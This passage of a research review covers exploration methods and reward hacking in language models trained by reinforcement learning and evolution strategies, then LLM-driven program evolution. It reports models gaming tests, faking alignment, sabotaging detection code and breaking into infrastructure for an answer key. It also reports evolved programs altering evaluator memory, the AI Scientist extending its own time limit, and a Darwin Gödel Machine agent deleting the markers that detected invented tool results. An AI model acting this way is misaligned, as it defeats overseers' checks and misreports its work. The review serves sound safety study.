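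Few runs and uneven tuning make these comparisons less reliable. Studies typically use five runs per game, and published baselines often come without any measure of variation. The evolution strategy scored 6,380 on Zaxxon in Salimans and colleagues' experiments and 9,885 in Conti and colleagues', perhaps because the settings differed. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between methods. Chalumeau and colleagues tested a range of settings for MAP-Elites and for DADS with task reward, and found that DADS was far more sensitive to them. Its strong result in one environment had depended on well-chosen settings.

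### Atari in 2026

None of the methods in the 2017 comparisons made real progress on Montezuma's Revenge. Among methods that use no hand-written knowledge of the game, the tree search in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* now has the best scores on three of the hardest Atari games.

| Average score | Tree search, then reinforcement learning | Go-Explore without domain knowledge | Best agent with a curiosity bonus |
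|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 196,312 | 43,791 | about 14,500 |
| Pitfall | 101,972 | 6,945 | about 16,200 |
| Venture | 6,436 | 2,281 | 2,583 |

The search runs many copies of the game at once, each taking mostly random actions for a few steps. It then picks the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties by choosing the least familiar state, as measured by random network distillation. Copies that have died restart from the chosen copy's saved game. This is evolutionary selection, but it acts on game states instead of networks. As in Go-Explore, reinforcement learning then turns the best routes into a reliable policy, and that stage takes far more computation than the exploration.

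The method therefore still uses both reward and unfamiliarity, and ranks reward first. Exploration failed when the researchers removed the measure of unfamiliarity. A task in which taking an early reward made a larger one unreachable could presumably still mislead the search. The method also needs resets, which the curiosity agents in the table did not use.

Without resets, progress has been slower. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, a reinforcement learner that plays one game at a time and discovers its own skills. One of its networks learns features of the screen that change slowly during play, such as which region of the game the character is in. For each feature, the agent learns one skill that raises it and another that lowers it, which tends to move the character across the game. In Private Eye, a single skill learned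 within the first 6% of training led the detective to a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach without the skill.

On ten difficult Atari games, Wayfarer beat the established single-game learners Rainbow and IQN and matched DreamerV3, which learns inside a model of the game and collects data from several copies. In a shorter test, the skills multiplied its median score by 2.5. But no agent in the comparison scored above zero on Pitfall. Wayfarer had learned to cross a deadly pool and climb out of holes, so it could explore parts of the game, but it never found a reward to learn from.

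### Pretrained models as explorers

Language models can explore without first being trained on the task, because they have already learned about doors, keys and goals in pretraining. Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, tested a language-model agent on Jericho, a set of text-based adventure games. The agent did about as well as the best reinforcement learning methods while using 100 to 800 times fewer interactions. With stronger language models, it beat all earlier methods on four of the six hardest games. The interaction count excludes what the model learned in pretraining, which may have included walkthroughs of these games.

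ARC-AGI-3 largely removes that advantage. Its unfamiliar turn-based games, many of them kept hidden, come with no instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting, with very little reward along the way. People can solve all of the games. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the ARC Prize team attributes its lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

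These models explore efficiently as well as successfully. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves, but 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write.

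An agent called Tycho goes further by having a model write a program that simulates the game, test it against what has happened, and plan with it. It solved all the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. However, elaborate tools do not always help. The three best open entries in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) all used small language models, and the winning team found that hand-made tools made its model worse.

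Pretrained models have therefore replaced task-specific exploration on this benchmark, but so far only the strongest ones. Several smaller models released in October and November 2026 still scored below 6%. The games are also deterministic, have fixed rules and goals, and don't require quick reactions. On Atari, the best results described here still come from agents trained on each game separately. Developers also still use reinforcement learning as an optimiser to train the pretrained models themselves.

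## Reward hacking in language models under reinforcement learning and evolution strategies

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the model is the policy and each piece of text it produces is an action. A program or another model scores the finished answer, for instance by running tests on code, and the model can exploit gaps in that check. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions a recent case in which agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark. Reward hacking during training is one suggested explanation, though nobody has shown that it was the cause.

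### What makes models hack more

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a programming problem has a test that expects a wrong answer, so only incorrect code passes every test. Every frontier model tested hacked at least sometimes in most of the tasks. Grok 4 hacked most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models date from 2025, so the results don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

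Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, mainly by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model hacked more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because the training had included many coding problems.

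Some of this increase probably reflects ability rather than inclination, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to hack at all. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model was a poor baseline, since it had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained this way. Letting models reason more also raised hacking, but only weakly. All six models tested hacked more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models hacked at least as much with no reasoning at all.

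Models that learn to hack rewards in training can also misbehave in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, through documents or prompts. They then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were exploitable. Once the model learned to hack, it began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in training. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to be aligned.

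One remedy left the reward and the optimiser unchanged. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. How the model interpreted the hack therefore seems to have mattered, as well as the hack itself. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover such hacks unaided, because the researchers had described them in advance.

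### Easier problems delay the hack

Wong and colleagues avoided this priming. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on programming problems where it could redefine the function that ran the tests, and so pass without solving anything. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that is now standard for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage:

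advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

GRPO then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. It uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it does not need a separate network to estimate one.

The three training sets were the same size, but the untrained model solved about 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. With nothing done to discourage hacking, the model ended up hacking in all ten runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Doubling the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

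Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers provide a competing signal. Under the GRPO formula, a hack's advantage shrinks as more of the other answers in its group are correct. Suppose every answer in a group of 16 either passes or fails, and one of the passing answers is a hack. If none of the other 15 is correct, the hack's advantage is 3.9. With three correct answers it is 1.7, and with eight it is 0.9. GRPO therefore reinforces a model's first hack much more strongly when honest attempts mostly fail.

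The reward was just as faulty in the easy set, since overwriting the tests still earned full marks on every problem. A perfect optimiser would have hacked there too. The easier problems helped because honest behaviour scored well enough for training to settle on it, as a local optimum that matched what the designers wanted.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of small grid tasks for studying AI safety. Its agents were competent enough at the start to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they discovered the safe one. The paper concludes that hacking follows from optimising a proxy with a capable model, whatever the details of training. If so, changing the optimiser should not prevent it.

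### Evolving all the weights of a language model

Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy (ES) in place of reinforcement learning. Their update is nearly the same as Salimans and colleagues', but it uses only 30 noisy copies of the model in each round. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights at most, so it was surprising that 30 copies were enough for models with billions.

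Several engineering choices make this practical. The program stores the random seed for each copy instead of the noise, and regenerates the noise when needed. It adds the noise to the model one layer at a time and then subtracts it. ES also needs much less memory than reinforcement learning because it never calculates a gradient through the network. Each copy answers by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, so all the variation between the copies' answers comes from their weights.

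The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The reward depends only on the final answer. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 puzzles for 500 rounds and tested them on 2,000 others. The reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, had the same number of trial answers, about three million. The table shows five of the models.

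| Model (billions of weights) | Accuracy before training | Best reinforcement learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES did best on all seven models using one group of settings for all of them, while each reinforcement learning run used the best of four groups. On standard mathematics tests, a 7-billion-weight model trained with ES was only competitive with published models trained by reinforcement learning. ES also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, an earlier set of puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, but Qiu and colleagues report no reinforcement learning result for comparison.

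### The conciseness test

To compare hacking, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights to give short answers. For each question they wrote the shortest correct answer, and the reward was

R = −|length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with length counted in characters. There were only two training questions. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the shortest answer, and the other was a logic question about penguins with the answer "No". The reward ignores content, so any single character earns full marks on the first question.

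Both methods ran for 1,000 rounds with four random seeds per setting, and produced 30 answers per question in each round. Qiu and colleagues tried 11 strengths, including zero, of GRPO's optional penalty for moving away from the original model, and used no penalty for ES. They tested the trained models on eight new questions, such as the capital of France, and sampled 20 answers to each. The table lists the settings with a mean reward above 0.85, where 1 means an answer of perfect length and 0 means one that is 2,000 characters too long or too short. Distance is the KL divergence from the original model.

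| Method | Mean reward | Mean distance | Hacking seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The hacked models produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. Models trained with ES never did this, even though nothing in their reward discouraged it, and they reached similar rewards while staying closer to the original model. Their rewards also varied less across seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008, compared with at least 0.038 for GRPO.

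This is the most direct comparison of the two optimisers on a faulty reward, but it is small. Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO "sometimes" hacked at the two lowest penalties, but do not say how many runs out of four did. The averages in the table leave out the runs that hacked, so they understate how far GRPO moved from the original model in those settings. A very light penalty was enough to stop the hacking, and GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167 earned almost the same reward as the better ES setting. ES still had the advantage of needing no penalty, and it stayed closer to the original model.

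In this test, a nonsense symbol also could not earn more than a correct answer of the shortest length, which already receives the maximum reward. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, earned more by circling than by racing. The conciseness test therefore shows which of several equally rewarded behaviours each method drifted towards, but provides little evidence about whether ES would avoid a hack that earns more than the intended behaviour.

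Both methods also stayed well short of the maximum reward. If the scale is linear, a mean reward of 0.919 means that answers were about 160 characters from the ideal length on average. The over-optimisation curves showed that a proxy can look harmless under moderate optimisation pressure and fail as the pressure increases.

### A cloud of models instead of one

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES optimises a group of models with slightly different weights, so a hack has to work across those differences. Reinforcement learning optimises a single model and can settle on a solution that would stop working if the weights changed slightly.

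They suggest that the difference in sampling is a second cause. GRPO samples randomly at every token, so it has many chances to produce an odd symbol, and a single one can be enough to hack the reward. ES adds random noise once to each copy of the model and then decodes greedily, so an answer the model would give only 1% of the time under random sampling never appears in training.

The test can't separate these causes, because the two methods differed in both respects and also in how far they moved the weights. Qiu and colleagues tried three noise levels for ES and saw no hacking at any of them, so the results don't show that more noise gives more protection. They acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for a related hypothesis, that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward.

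One experiment would be to take a model that GRPO had taught to hack, add the noise that ES uses, and measure the reward of the noisy copies. The noise would be a plausible explanation for the difference between GRPO and ES only if most copies lost the hack and scored badly. Running ES with randomly sampled answers would test the effect of greedy decoding.

Even if the explanation is right, it applies only to hacks that stop working when the weights change slightly. Other hacks, such as overwriting the tests, may withstand these changes as well as any other skill, and averaging would then favour them. The Q*bert bug persisted despite this kind of averaging.

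Other forms of evolutionary search over language models can also lead to reward hacking. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, which evolves the instructions given to a model and leaves its weights unchanged. A second language model rewrites an instruction after reading how it performed, and the new version joins the pool if it earns more reward than the old one on the same tasks. In one of their three environments, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following the hint. In another, simulated users who trusted AI rewarded the model for agreeing with their delusions.

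Here the hacks did earn more than honest behaviour, and the search generally found them, so hacking rose and the true reward fell. This is weaker evidence against evolution than it looks, because the rewriting model was explicitly told to look for hacks in those runs. Prompt evolution also lacks the averaging over noisy weights that is supposed to protect ES. However, its hacks are usually written in plain English in the instructions, and deleting those passages reduced the hacking and raised the true reward.

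Changes within reinforcement learning can help too. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of the weight updates changes much more in runs that hack than in clean ones. Restricting the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed hacking on mathematics problems. So even if ES succeeded in larger and better-controlled experiments, that would not show that designers have to abandon reinforcement learning.

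### One good answer or many different ones

Two studies from August 2026 compare ES with reinforcement learning on how widely a model's answers range. They use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second. It solves 50% of the problems however many answers it gives to each. Another model has a 40% chance of solving each problem with one answer, and an almost 100% chance of getting at least one of 32 answers right. The second model is more useful to someone who can check many answers, but less useful to someone who wants only one.

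Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics with ES and GRPO, using the same amount of computation for each method (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*). In the table below, the first three rows show averages over six tests, including four outside mathematics, and the last row shows the average over four mathematics tests.

| Model (billions of weights) | One answer: original | One answer: GRPO | One answer: ES | 32 answers: original | 32 answers: GRPO | 32 answers: ES |
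|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (1.5) | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

Every model scored higher after GRPO when given one try, and higher after ES when given 32. GRPO often left a model less likely than the original to find a correct answer in 32 tries, because it concentrates probability on the answers that already succeed. But the differences are mostly small, and ES may have preserved the variety of the 7-billion-weight model's answers only because it taught the model little. After ES, that model scored slightly below the original with one try and about the same with 32.

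Ba and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the wider coverage. Suppose two noisy copies solve a problem with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If each gives one answer, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 84%. Two answers from a single model that succeeds half the time give a 75% chance. In general, a varied population does at least as well as a single model with the same average success rate. However, ES keeps only the centre of its population, so the final model benefits only if the update preserves this advantage. Ba and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions, including that the updated model's success rates stay close enough to those of the better copies.

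In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) counted the problems that a 7-billion-weight mathematics model learned to solve in training and the problems it stopped being able to solve, across three tests. ES gained 84 problems and lost 24, while a published reinforcement learning version of the same model gained 52 and lost 106. This is evidence against the suspicion that ES merely learns less. When the reinforcement learning model failed on a problem that the original could solve, it often gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. ES also did better when the final answer was the most common one among many samples, so its variety was useful even without a way to check answers.

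Hayes and colleagues work in the same laboratory as Qiu, who co-wrote the paper. They trained both the ES and the reinforcement learning versions themselves for models of up to 8 billion weights on school mathematics. For the mathematics model and for models of 14 and 32 billion weights, they compared ES with reinforcement learning models published by other teams, so the training recipes differed as well as the optimiser.

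These studies scored answers against known solutions, so they show how ES and reinforcement learning behave when the reward is largely right. They don't show that wide coverage makes a model resistant to reward hacking. With a faulty check and many samples, a more varied model might even be more likely to produce an answer that exploits the check, much as best-of-n selection does.

### Weaker results and forgetting

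Other groups have not reproduced ES's large lead over GRPO on Countdown. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Qiu's ES program on two small models and four reasoning tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, the Llama model with 1 billion weights reached 15.2% with ES, close to the 16.8% in Qiu's experiment, but it reached 37.6% with GRPO, compared with Qiu's best GRPO result of 14.5%. The two studies' results for that model therefore differ mainly in how well GRPO did. Qiu and colleagues also tried the GRPO software that Abdi used, with its default settings, and ES still did better, so the settings may matter more than the software.

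Abdi and colleagues also found that training a model on one task with ES made it worse at another. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady with GRPO. The evidence for this forgetting comes from one model, one training task and one test.

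Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got a more mixed result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they trained it on each of four tasks separately for 300 rounds, ES scored higher than GRPO on all four, with 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown. When they trained it on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 rounds each, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Its score on an instruction-following test rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

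ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO in these experiments. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in the space of weights have little effect on the reward, so the scores do not tell ES which way to go, and the leftover noise accumulates. Their theory predicts

distance² ≈ α² × d × T / N

where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the population. With α at 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 copies, the predicted distance is 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 rounds, the prediction is 173 and so was the measurement. Almost all the movement, in other words, is what random noise alone would produce.

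Part of the case for ES in the conciseness test was that the trained model stayed close to the original. Qiu and colleagues measured that distance in the model's answers to a few short questions, much like the ones in training. Hoy and colleagues found something similar on the task being trained, but answers to other tasks changed much more under ES. Training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. A small change on familiar questions therefore doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed little on other tasks.

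Ba and colleagues dispute that large weight changes imply forgetting. In their runs, ES moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO, but performance on tasks outside the training set mostly did not decline. They could also undo most of the small weight changes without losing the gains on the trained task. They attribute Abdi's result to overfitting, because that model trained on only 200 examples. Hoy's models also trained on 200 examples per task, so the same explanation may apply. None of these experiments varied only the number of examples.

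The accuracy comparisons cover models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, but the conciseness test used only one model, with 7 billion. Computation is probably not the main obstacle to a larger hacking test, because Ba and colleagues found that bigger models need fewer noisy copies. At 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64. Wong's programming environment is public and contains a hack that earns more reward than an honest solution, so researchers could run ES on it with the reward unchanged.

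## Evolving programs with language models, with and without a fixed score

Evolutionary search can also use a language model to write the candidates, without changing the model's weights. The model rewrites programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the better ones go into later prompts. *Eureka* evolved reward functions this way, but the method is best known for its results in mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate completely.

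Researchers evolved programs long before language models, but they had to design the mutations by hand for each problem. A language model trained on human code can make larger changes to a program that still leave it running and making sense.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presents FunSearch, a method from Google DeepMind that found new results on the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with no three in a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps round so that 3 counts as 0. Three different points are in a line if they add up to zero in every coordinate. In two dimensions the largest possible set has four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would complete a line with (0,0)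 and (1,1). Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions.

The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first treats all points alike. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose two stored programs, favouring high scores and short code.
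2. Put them in a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and have the language model write version 2.
3. Run the new version. Its score is the size of the set it produces.
4. Store it if it works. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.

To keep the programs varied, FunSearch divides them into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

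In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only four of 140 runs found it, and the search used about a million samples from a fast, fairly weak model. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the models had no advanced knowledge of the problem and attributed the creativity to hill climbing in the space of programs.

FunSearch also raised the lower bound on how fast the largest sets grow with the number of dimensions. The capacity C measures this growth. It is the upper limit of cₙ^(1/n), where cₙ is the size of the largest set in n dimensions. The 512-point set shows only that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, which is below the earlier bound of 2.2180. FunSearch therefore evolved recipes for combining small sets into large ones, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program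 and noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates. They restricted the search to symmetric recipes and reached 2.2202, so more than four fifths of the improvement came after people had interpreted the program. The total improvement was the largest in 20 years, though the result is still far from the best upper bound of 2.756.

### AlphaEvolve and later systems

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, in May 2025 and has used it to improve its data centres, chip design and AI training. FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, so it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve maintains variety with islands or MAP-Elites, using features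 such as a program's length. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports improvements to 14 matrix-multiplication algorithms. One of them multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They usually had it evolve programs that search for an answer instead of programs that produce one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One call to the language model, which takes a lot of compute, can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little. The score also depends on how far the search has got, so programs that explore broadly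 may do well early on and those that make fine adjustments later.

Stronger models usually made better suggestions, but runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the weaker models added useful variety. On one simple problem, many runs with a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars, but on a harder problem the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

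AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also reports beating two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with equal budgets.

### Why a checkable score helps

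A large cap set is hard to find but easy to check. For a set of 512 points, a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs, work out the third point on each pair's line and confirm that it is not in the set. A larger set that passes this test is what the mathematicians want, whatever program produced it. The proxy and the true objective are nearly the same, so optimising hard is much safer than it was with average traffic speed. Computer code also suits the method, because a machine can run it, time it and compare its output with known answers. However, tests rarely cover everything a user needs.

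The score also has to reflect partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof. This is a limit of their method rather than of AI in general, since Dharna and colleagues report that AI has now solved some important open problems autonomously. AlphaEvolve also works less well when the score doesn't rise smoothly towards a solution. A checkable score reduces the risk of misspecification, but it can still be sparse or deceptive.

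Writing the score can also take longer than it seems. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. The difference may be that finding out what a first evaluator leaves out takes much longer than writing it.

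### Programs that interfere with their evaluators

Even when the score is correctly defined, programs can exploit flaws in the code that computes it. Novikov described several ways FunSearch's programs did this. Some changed their input or variables shared with the rest of the program. Others returned the wrong type of number, or unusual outputs that the scoring code handled badly. In one case, FunSearch found where the computer stored the correct answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

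These exploits don't cast doubt on the cap set, because anyone can check the 512 points without running the program that found them. An evolved algorithm is harder to separate from its evaluation, since the evaluator has to run it to measure how well it works.

An evolved program has more ways to exploit its evaluation than an evolved robot gait does. A network that controls a simulated robot can only move the robot's joints, so it can exploit only the simulator's physics or a flaw in the score. A program can do anything the computer running it allows, which may include changing the evaluator's data. Novikov's impression was that evolving code is probably more prone to reward hacking than evolving more restricted objects, though he gave no rates. Dharna and colleagues also describe the AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. When an experiment reached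 its two-hour limit, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

A program may be able to exploit a language-model evaluator without tampering with it. ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, sorts them into a MAP-Elites archive by which of ten skills each puzzle requires. One model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments that described simple code as requiring advanced skills. The second model based its labels on these comments, so the archive filled with puzzles that looked diverse but weren't. The exploit affected the description of behaviour that the archive used to tell puzzles apart. The researchers fixed it by showing the second model only the code.

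Rainbow Teaming, which uses MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, had a similar problem. A classifier scored how likely each response was to be unsafe. Some prompts were so unusual that the classifier labelled safe responses to them as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them, which was harder to exploit.

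### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent consists of tools and instructions around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on coding benchmarks instead.

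In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of itself. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on another benchmark, Polyglot, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

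The score fell twice along the best SWE-bench agent's line of ancestors. The archive therefore preserved lower-scoring agents that led to better ones, although a fixed score still guided the search. A version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse, as did one in which the original agent did all the editing. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not trained on, so its gains were not limited to one benchmark.

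The gaming happened in a different experiment. The underlying model sometimes wrote out results for tools it had not used, such as tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers' code added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model's own text contained these markers, it was imitating a tool. The score, averaged over three tasks, had a maximum of 2. One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate methods, such as removing imitated tool calls from the output. Another reached 2 after only two modifications, by deleting the code that added the markers, so the model could still invent tool results without being detected.

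Zhang and colleagues had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the detection code from them. The researchers report that gaming was more frequent when they didn't hide this code, but give no rates. Hiding the detection code therefore seems to help, though it did not prevent this case. The researchers could see what had happened because the archive recorded every code change.

In this version, agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later systems change this design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive whole branches of the family tree are, which should give credit to a weak agent with strong descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Agents with this access could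 get better at improving themselves, but they would also have more parts of the system to tamper with.

### POET and OMNI

Other systems have no single score for the whole search. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), from 2019, generates obstacle courses and evolves two-legged walkers to cross them. It begins with an easy course and one walker, then creates new courses by changing features such as the width of gaps or the height of stumps. It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, favoring those that differ from earlier ones. An evolution strategy trains a walker on each course. POET also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker when another performs better there, so a skill learned on one course can help on another.

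Nobody specifies which course POET should end up with, but the walker on each course still trains on a fixed reward for moving forward without falling. People also chose the obstacle types and decided what counts as too easy or too hard. If the walking reward were faulty, more courses would only give the walkers more places to exploit it.

When a system chooses from a much wider range of tasks, an agent can keep learning trivial variations forever. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) looks for tasks on which the agent is making progress, and asks a language model which of them are interesting given what the agent can already do. People made this kind of choice on Picbreeder. OMNI-EPIC extends OMNI by using a language model to write the code for new environments, including the rewards and the tests for success. A model then judges whether each task is interestingly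 different from similar ones in the archive.

Human intent enters OMNI through the text the judge learned from and the wording of its instructions. The wording can matter a great deal, as when a small change to Llama 2's instructions made the NetHack agent look for the real Oracle instead of a hallucinated one. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model also writes the reward for each new environment, and it can make the same mistakes people make when they write rewards.

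In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn that models of interestingness may be misaligned with human values and favour results that are new but misleading or uninformative. They do not report a case in which OMNI's judge failed in this way. ACES and Rainbow Teaming make the risk plausible, because a search that keeps whatever its judge approves will also keep results the judge approves by mistake.

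### Better objectives or fewer objectives?

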